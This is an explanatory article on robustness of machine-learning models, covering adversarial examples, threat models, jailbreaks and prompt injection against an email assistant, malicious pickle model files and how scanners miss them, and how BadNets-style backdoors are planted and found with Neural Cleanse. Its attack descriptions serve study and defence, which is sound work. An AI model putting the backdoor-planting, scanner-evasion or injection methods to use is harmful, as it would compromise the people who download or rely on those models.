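# Robustness against a single risk: scanning models, probing for failures and defending against adversarial attacks

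## What an adversarial example is and what it means to be robust against one risk

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs in which a change too small for a person to see makes an image-recognition program name the wrong object, often with high confidence. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such interference. It depends on the kind of interference, so a model can withstand small changes to pixels and still fail when somebody puts a sticker on the photographed object. Engineers therefore usually pick one identified way the model can fail, called the hazard, and assess and defend the model with respect to it.

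Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, from 2013 onwards. They have since shifted their attention to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problems have become harder to define, solve and measure in these models.

### Classifiers, gradients and language models

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, an email or a file, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, gives the example of ResNet-50, a fifty-layer neural network that was trained on a million images and sorts pictures into 1,000 object categories. The label usually comes with a confidence score, which expresses how certain the prediction is.

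The network receives a picture as a list of numbers that record the brightness of its pixels. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive steps, and the multipliers, called weights, determine the output. To set the weights, a developer feeds the network labelled pictures and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels, keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

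A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. It writes by choosing a piece, adding it to the end and repeating. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, so that its output causes actions. Many problems with agents arise because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page the model opens all reach it as text.

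### The discovery

Spammers were disguising telltale words and adding words typical of legitimate email well before deep learning became common. Early research on such evasion dealt mostly with linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a method for attacking any classifier that has a usable gradient. In a demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7, though the picture only weakly resembled a 7.

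Their more serious test concerned programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. They set the detectors to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the detector's weights and instead trained an imitation of it on 100 files did only slightly worse.

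Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every picture they tried, they searched for the smallest damaging change and found an altered copy that looked nearly the same but received a wrong label. In one randomly drawn set of pictures, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be unaffected by tiny changes, since these cannot turn one object into another.

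Two of their measurements shaped the later debate. First, random noise did far less harm than smaller, deliberately chosen changes. On one small network for handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) caused an error on every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Second, the altered images often fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on entirely different pictures, though the rate ranged from 2% to 87% between pairs of digit classifiers.

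A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the textbook example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, using the gradient to choose each direction. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

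Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended this work beyond digital images in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. OpenAI's account for general readers describes altered pictures that still fooled a classifier after they were printed on plain paper and photographed with a smartphone. In one case, the classifier labelled a washer as a safe.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too regular, contrary to the early guess that they are wildly irregular, with rare pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. In their account, the networks behave much like a linear model, which computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n.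 With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum grows by 0.1 for 100 inputs and by 100 for 100,000 inputs, although no input moves by more than 0.01. Random noise is harmless because its shifts mostly cancel.

The evidence that linearity causes these errors is good for simple models and suggestive for deep ones. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under this attack, even though the change (of size 0.25) left the digits readable. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so an attack derived by assuming linearity also works on nonlinear networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that errors fill broad, continuous regions rather than the fine pockets implied by the older guess. When the deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an attacked image, they gave the same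 wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain all the errors or all the transfer between models.

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network should give weight to patterns that no person can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) answers that these patterns are useful. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. It is robust if the agreement survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that isn't robust is called fragile, or "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks learn fragile features along with robust ones.

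To test the idea, they built a training set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label looked wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the false classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule that made the visible shapes consistently indicate the wrong class. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on those pictures produced a considerably more robust network.

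Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause of adversarial examples, and they cite some, built by another researcher, that exploit no such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that the fragile patterns are useful features at all. The relabelling experiment leaves some room for this doubt, because it took the patterns from one supervised classifier and used another, trained in much the same way, to show that they were useful.

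Another line of work explains adversarial examples through geometry. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.01 in size, so nearly all of the surface lies within a few hundredths of any given equator. If a classifier errs only on a cap that holds 1% of the surface, the cap's edge is about 0.023 from the equator parallel to it. A typical point is therefore about 0.023 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proposed that a low but non-zero error rate produces adversarial examples in this way when there are many dimensions, and observed the effect in networks trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved a general version, that if a class takes up enough of the space, almost every point lies a short step from it, whatever the shape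 of the boundary.

These results are exact, but they depend on their conditions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a classifier for the two spheres that learns from a modest amount of data and makes almost no errors, whether or not it is attacked. So having many dimensions does not by itself make a task hopeless, even if standard networks fail at this one. It is also unclear whether photographs resemble the spheres closely enough for the theorems to apply.

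Since 2025, several papers have looked for the mechanism inside the network. In superposition, a network packs in more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. In small artificial models, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) predicted the best attacks from how the features were arranged, and the rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements converged. The paper treats superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) considers the stronger possibility that superposition is the main cause, while acknowledging that no explanation is widely accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this work to the fragile features by explaining that a network trained on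 attacked inputs drops them and so has fewer features left to pack.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If linearity is the cause, a different kind of network should help, and if fragile features are the cause, a training method that penalises reliance on them should. If the geometric account is right, little will help except a drastic cut in the error rate. The fragile-features account has the most direct support for photographs, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the data and the networks changed as predicted. It fits well with the linear account, which describes how an attacker can move many weak signals at once.

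### Four hazards

Altered inputs are one of several hazards. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first decade, separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. The main hazard of the second kind is the backdoor. This is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, sets off. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might label stop signs with a small yellow square as speed limits but read every other sign correctly.

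Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes the model act against its user's intent, so the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker. Usage varies, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for the hidden kind.

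Robustness against any of these hazards differs from general reliability. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that ordinary testing assumes test examples come independently from the same source as the training examples. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the input. The digit network that made no errors under mild noise but failed on every attacked image was reliable by the standard of ordinary testing but not robust to attack. Conversely, a program that answers "cat" to every picture is useless, even though an attack can never change its answer. Vassilev and colleagues therefore leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy.

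Engineers take one hazard at a time largely because this lets them measure their results. For image classifiers, for example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, failure means a wrong label, and the score is accuracy on a test set. Shared definitions like these let laboratories compare results, but a good score shows robustness only to the attacks and failures they cover. Rando and colleagues contrast this with the aim that a language model should never produce "harmful" text, where "harmful" has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on the attacker. They also point out that even the narrow pixel problem remains largely unsolved, and that solving it would be necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

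### Scanning, probing and defending

Work on a hazard takes three forms. Scanning checks a model's file, weights or internal activity for signs of tampering before anyone uses the model. Probing searches for inputs that make the model fail. Defending changes the model, or the system around it, so that the model fails less often or does less damage when it fails.

Suppose a company downloads the road-sign classifier. Its engineers scan the model and find no trace of tampering. This has almost no bearing on adversarial examples, since the panda picture worked on a network that no one had tampered with. The engineers then probe the classifier with small pixel changes and find few failures. If the scan missed a backdoor, this search will probably miss it too, because it tries only small changes, and the yellow square that triggers the backdoor changes a few pixels by a large amount. Retraining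 the classifier on slightly altered pictures may improve its score against small changes without removing its response to the yellow square.

A model can pass a test for one risk and still be vulnerable to that risk. When Biggio and colleagues first attacked their detectors of malicious PDFs, the neural networks looked much more robust than the other classifiers. The gradient was close to zero over wide regions, so the attack's search stalled after a few steps for most of the malicious files. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards files resembling harmless ones, and the attack evaded the same networks much more easily.

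## Define the attacker, the allowed changes and what counts as failure

Work on a hazard begins with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they have. Engineers also define what counts as a failure and set the highest failure rate they will accept. If two teams skip this step, they can attack the same classifier and correctly report accuracies of 5% and 95% on the attacked pictures, because one team allowed much larger changes than the other.

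### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Causing a road-sign classifier to make any mistake is easier than making it read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by the property of the system that the attacker damages. Availability attacks stop or slow the system, integrity attacks make its output wrong, and privacy attacks extract information. For generative systems, such as chatbots, they add misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions. They separately list supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a model before its user receives it.

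Each attack in the taxonomy has a number, so a specification can refer to it exactly. Altered images fall under evasion (NISTAML.022), and planted triggers fall under backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under availability, integrity and privacy, since a hidden instruction might stall an assistant, falsify its summary of a document or make it leak mail. The term "prompt injection" alone therefore doesn't identify the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

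NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their remedies, and adds an index of these attacks alongside the general one. According to the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still classify attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The term comes from an executive order of September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

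Attackers differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack they can see the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box level between the two and a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model. According to the paper, most research on robustness assumes a white-box attacker because that attacker is the strongest and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy can fail because an attacker can work from an imitation of the model, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors.

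An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. An attacker may have a full copy of a road-sign classifier but be able to alter only the sign, or know nothing about an email assistant but be able to write to it every day. The attacker's budget covers computing time, money, queries to the model and attempts on the real target. More of any of these usually helps the attacker, so readers cannot compare two results unless they know the budget for both.

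### The allowed changes

The perturbation set, written S(x), contains every altered version of an input x that the threat model allows, including x itself. For images, researchers usually define it with a norm, which expresses the size of a change as a single number. Let δ be the change, so that the altered picture is x + δ, and let δᵢ be the change to the i-th of the n numbers that make up the picture. The two most common limits are:

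- ℓ∞ limit: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so no single number may change by more than ε.
- ℓ2 limit: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε, so the whole change, treated as an arrow in n dimensions, may be no longer than ε.

An ordinary colour picture stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Programs usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change each original number by up to 8. If a pixel has red at 200, green at 30 and blue at 4, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208 and green from 22 to 38. Blue may range from 0 to 12, because no value can go below zero. The pixel's colour barely changes, but the attacker may alter every pixel at once and choose separately whether to raise or lower each number.

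An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker could change one number by half the scale, about 127 of 255 steps, or all 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 steps each. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would allow only the second change.

Neither limit suits a sticker, which alters a small area completely, or a rotation, which changes many pixel values greatly but leaves the sign legible. A threat model that includes these attacks needs other sets of allowed changes, such as "any colours inside a square that covers 5% of the picture" or "any rotation of up to 15 degrees". Changes to text are even harder to define, because inserting "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Schwinn and colleagues observe that counting edits does not capture meaning.

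They give two reasons for setting a limit. It can reflect a practical restriction, such as the attacker's need to go unnoticed. It also keeps the test informative, because an attacker with no limits can typically get past any defence. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, and a classifier that labelled it "speed limit" would be correct.

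### Failure and robust error

For a classifier, failure normally means a wrong label. The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that at least one allowed version of a randomly drawn input makes it fail:

R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here y is the correct label for x, and E averages over the inputs that the model will receive. The term 1{f(x′) ≠ y} equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum lets the attacker choose x′, so an input counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one allowed version of it. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(f). Since S(x) includes the unaltered input, robust error can never be lower than ordinary error. Enlarging S(x) can only raise robust error or leave it the same.

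Schwinn and colleagues use a related formula for a single input, which measures how far the model's output can move from the original. By that measure, the program that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust. R(f) avoids this result because it compares the model's output with the correct label.

Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable for most practical networks, so engineers find upper and lower bounds instead. A successful attack proves that some allowed change causes a failure, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can alter the answer. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 350 of the 1,000 road signs in a test set, and certificates cover 400 that it labels correctly. The classifier's robust accuracy on this set is then between 40% and 65%. Running only the attack gives the upper figure, which a better attack might lower.

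The failure rule can also be narrower than "any wrong label". Misreading a speed limit of 50 as 60 is less dangerous than missing a stop sign, so a carmaker might count only certain errors, or weight each error by how dangerous it is. The rule should be clear enough that two people who apply it to the same output reach the same verdict.

### The acceptable failure rate

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone has analysed the risk. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes. No general threshold exists for teams to adopt. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of tolerable risk because it depends so heavily on the application.

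Evaluators must also state whether an attack success rate is measured per attempt or per targeted user. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of fooling an assistant, an attacker who sends 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even at 0.1% per email, the probability is nearly 10%. A rate that looks reassuring per attempt can therefore be alarming per targeted user.

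A failure rate measured before release may not hold, since attackers keep looking for new methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Under that approach, an operator checks the failure rate for as long as the system is in use.

### Two worked specifications

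The table applies these choices to a road-sign classifier and to an email assistant, an agent that can read, search, delete and send a user's mail. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Road-sign classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Altered images (NISTAML.022) | Prompt injection by email (NISTAML.015) |
| Goal | Cause any wrong label | Make the assistant send private mail to an outsider, delete mail or set up a forwarding rule |
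| Knowledge | White-box: weights, gradients and all defences | Black-box: the product and a general description of its defences, but no weights |
| Access | The digital picture, after the camera has taken it; no access to training data | Incoming mail only; no access to the developer's instructions or the user's requests |
| Budget | 10,000 runs of the model per picture | 1,000 practice runs on the attacker's own account, then 10 emails to each user |
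| Allowed changes | Up to 8/255 on every colour value (ℓ∞) | Any subject line, body and attachments, up to 5,000 words per email |
| Failure | The classifier gives any label but the correct one | The tool log shows one of the three actions and the user did not ask for it |
| Acceptable result | Robust accuracy of at least 90%; clean accuracy, on unaltered pictures, of at least 98% | Failure for at most 1 in 1,000 attacked users; at least 95% of ordinary tasks completed |
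| Outside the specification | Stickers, rotations, planted triggers | Misleading summaries, instructions on web pages, malicious users |

The road-sign attacker has white-box knowledge because they could download the same classifier file that the company did. A robust accuracy of 90% still leaves one sign in ten open to attack. A carmaker could accept that only if the car had a second source of information, such as a map of speed limits.

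For the email assistant, a program can detect failures by comparing the log of the assistant's actions with the user's request. If the attacker sends each user ten emails and the tries are independent, a limit of 1 in 1,000 users means that each email can succeed only about 1 time in 10,000. The requirement on ordinary tasks prevents an assistant that refuses to do anything from passing.

### The dispute over small pixel changes

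Few real attackers resemble the road-sign attacker in the table. Someone who can alter images inside a car's computer could probably do more damage by other means, and a vandal at the roadside can cover the sign or pull it down. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection, arguing that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes too small to see.

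Defenders of the simple limit answer that it makes progress measurable. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can compare methods and build on earlier results only if they work on well-defined problems, and that a field unable to solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. It proposes that every paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A demonstration against a deployed product can be valuable without a formal limit if the potential harm is clear.

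Rando and colleagues claim that general robustness requires withstanding small changes. This is right for any attacker who could make small changes as well as larger ones, because enlarging the perturbation set S(x) never lowers the robust error. It does not hold for the vandal with a sticker, who can change a few pixels a lot but cannot finely adjust the rest. Neither the sticker set nor the 8/255 set contains the other, so a classifier could fail at 8/255 and withstand stickers, or the reverse. A score at 8/255 is a good way to compare defences against small changes, but a carmaker worried about vandals needs a second specification that covers stickers.

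### Why language-model hazards are harder to define and score

Researchers limit changes to images partly to preserve the correct answer, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Rando and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks. A developer wants the model to avoid harmful text whatever the input, so the attack does not have to resemble an original input. In many studies, the attacker can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. That would make a test of an image classifier pointless, because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

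Removing the limits allows some trivial successes. If a user types a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the model may comply without revealing any new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Scoring is also less certain, because a program can check whether a label is correct but someone has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful. Early studies searched the model's reply for fixed phrases, and later ones mostly asked another language model to act as judge. Rando and colleagues found several faults in using models as judges. Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless, and some attacks fool the judge along with the model. A defence can also look better than it is if its filter resembles the judge. In the extreme case, the defence blocks everything the judge would flag and automatically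 gets a perfect score. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing, though newer models may do better.

A low total score on a benchmark may reflect the developer's choice of rules rather than a weakness under attack. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. They recommend measuring each kind of harm separately. They also recommend using openly available models, because companies often update their own models without notice and a second team may be unable to test the same version.

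Some researchers doubt that language models have made the task harder in principle. Rando and colleagues report the view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the developer wants to prevent one behaviour everywhere rather than have the model choose the right label in each context. Others argue that the work looks messy because it now addresses real security problems, or that layers of imperfect defences may make failure unlikely enough.

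The email assistant gives the first view some support, because a program can check fairly well whether it follows the rule "Never send private mail to an outsider unless the user asks". But Rando and colleagues include prompt injection among the hazards for which success is hard to define and attacks are hard to bound. The specification above makes success easier to define by listing three forbidden actions, though it ignores misleading summaries. It does little to bound the attacks, because there are far too many possible emails of up to 5,000 words for any test to cover.

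### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties of this kind on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. In the July 2024 text from the EU's legal database, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, paragraph 5 requires the systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

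Paragraph 5 does not name prompt injection, though its general wording appears to cover it. It also sets no perturbation limit, attack budget or maximum failure rate. It requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks, which leaves the provider to write and justify the threat model.

The Act's vocabulary can mislead engineers because paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. The Commission's summary covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns differences between a model's training data and the data it later receives.

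The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a twelve-month delay, to 2 August 2028.

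Article 15 may not directly bind either of the two systems in the table. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, vehicle-approval law governs AI built into cars, and Article 15 does not apply directly to that AI. An assistant for ordinary correspondence is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a provider that sold the same assistant to rank job applications would have to comply with Article 15.

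## Scan a downloaded classifier for harmful code and hidden triggers

A company that downloads a road-sign classifier from a public website takes on two risks. The file may run harmful code when an engineer opens it, and the weights may contain a backdoor. Engineers should check the file for harmful code first, because they usually have to open it to examine the weights.

### Why opening a model can run code

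Many models arrive as pickle files. Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows in order to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions only put numbers and names in place, but some import a function from any library on the computer and call it with values from the file. These calls normally rebuild the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to run operating system commands while the file is loading, before the model has classified anything.

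*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a file uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The uploader presented it as a language model whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it gave an outsider a command line on the user's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it.

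Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, not instructions to run, but pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. A safe format also doesn't protect users from separate Python code that a repository's owner asks them to run.

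An engineer who has to use pickle can choose a restricted loader, which imports only functions on an approved list. However, it also blocks some harmless models. PickleBall, which creates such a list for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious files in one test set, along with 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### What file scanners find and miss

A file scanner normally reads the instructions without running them. Most scanners compare the names of the imported functions with a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. A name is weak evidence, because the same function can appear in an attack or in a harmless model. For example, attackers can use the Python function getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, but the popular YOLO object-detection models also use it to rebuild their layers. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled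 unsafe, mostly YOLO models, and found nothing malicious. The scanners ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged all 21.

The table compares two tests from 2026. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Ali and Case used the 252 harmless and 84 malicious files of the PickleBall set, which also supplied some of Qin and colleagues' files.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, Qin and colleagues | Harmless files flagged, Qin and colleagues | Malicious files missed, Ali and Case | Harmless files flagged, Ali and Case |
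|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 11% | 6% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 6% | 6% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 98% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | – | – | 2% | 36% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | – | – |
| ModelShield | – | – | 44% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner could not read, which makes ModelScan look better than it was because it failed to read about a fifth of the collection. The two papers disagree sharply about how many malicious files Fickling misses. Ali and Case report that it could not parse PyTorch's archive format, while Qin and colleagues got it to read 98.9% of their files, perhaps with a different version. Both papers found that Fickling flags nearly every harmless model, so an alarm is almost no evidence that a model is malicious.

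DITTO and ModelShield raised few false alarms, though each was tested by its own developers. DITTO traces how a file uses each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge whether that use is consistent with rebuilding a model. The results depend on the language model chosen. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. ModelShield runs the model in an isolated process and monitors its requests to the operating system. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message, so whether they count as misses depends on the definition of failure.

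Attackers can also hide a pickle inside a file that the scanner cannot open. Ali and Case put malicious pickles into five kinds of compressed file that Python's Joblib library can load, and ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit missed all five. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan, as run on Hugging Face, labelled all of the paper's test attacks "not a pickle". Another scanner on the site raised false alarms about models with custom layers.

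False alarms far outnumber real ones when malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 uploaded models and got 565 alarms, of which 8 were real. ModelShield caught 5 of those 8. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the flagged instructions. Scanners can also miss malicious files, so even a file that passes is best opened on an isolated computer that holds no passwords.

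### How a trigger gets into the weights

A file scan that finds no harmful code is not evidence that the weights are free of backdoors. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors removes any harmful instructions but leaves the weights, including any backdoor in them, unchanged.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how someone who trains a network for a customer can plant a backdoor. For the road-sign classifier, the attacker copies some training photographs of stop signs, adds a small yellow square to each copy and changes its label to "speed limit". The attacker then mixes the copies into the ordinary training set and trains the network as usual. Training lowers the loss over all the pictures together, so the network learns to classify stop signs with the square as speed limit signs while also learning the ordinary signs.

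The customer's accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because the test photographs contain no yellow squares. Gu and colleagues' networks matched the best available performance on the customer's own samples. Even if one photograph in a test set of 1,000 contained the square, the error would lower the measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and look like any other mistake.

Other attacks leave fewer traces in the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned pictures that look normal and triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car in the scene. An attacker with a finished network can skip training and edit the weights by hand, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

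### Reconstructing the trigger

If one small square can turn any sign into a speed limit, an engineer can search for it without knowing what it looks like. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, based a scanner on this idea. The engineer needs the model and a set of ordinary pictures, but no example of the trigger. The method works as follows:

1. Pick a label t and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
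2. Look for a patch that makes the classifier give the label t to every picture. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers it. The patched picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.
3. Use the gradient to make the patch both effective and small, by minimising the average loss for label t on the patched pictures plus λ times the sum of the mask. That sum is the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones.
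4. Repeat the search for every label and compare the sizes.

A patch that makes a clean classifier label every sign a speed limit has to cover much of the picture, but if a backdoor targets that label, a patch about as large as the trigger is enough. The scanner therefore flags any label whose patch is unusually small.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search finds patches of 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 101, 99, 103 and 20 pixels. The median size is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, which gives about 3.7. The smallest patch is 79.5 pixels below the median, so its outlier index is 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, which is above the threshold of 2. No other label has an index above 1.5.

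The method uses medians because one extreme value barely changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the small patch would raise the standard deviation to about 24, so its score would be only 3.

An index just above 2 is much weaker evidence of a hidden trigger than an index of 21. If the patch sizes of a clean classifier followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. The test would then wrongly flag a clean classifier with ten labels about one time in five.

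The search also produces an approximate copy of the trigger, which engineers can inspect and later use to repair the classifier. A scan requires one search per label, so scanning ResNet-50, which has 1,000 labels, takes 1,000 searches.

### Examining neurons and weights

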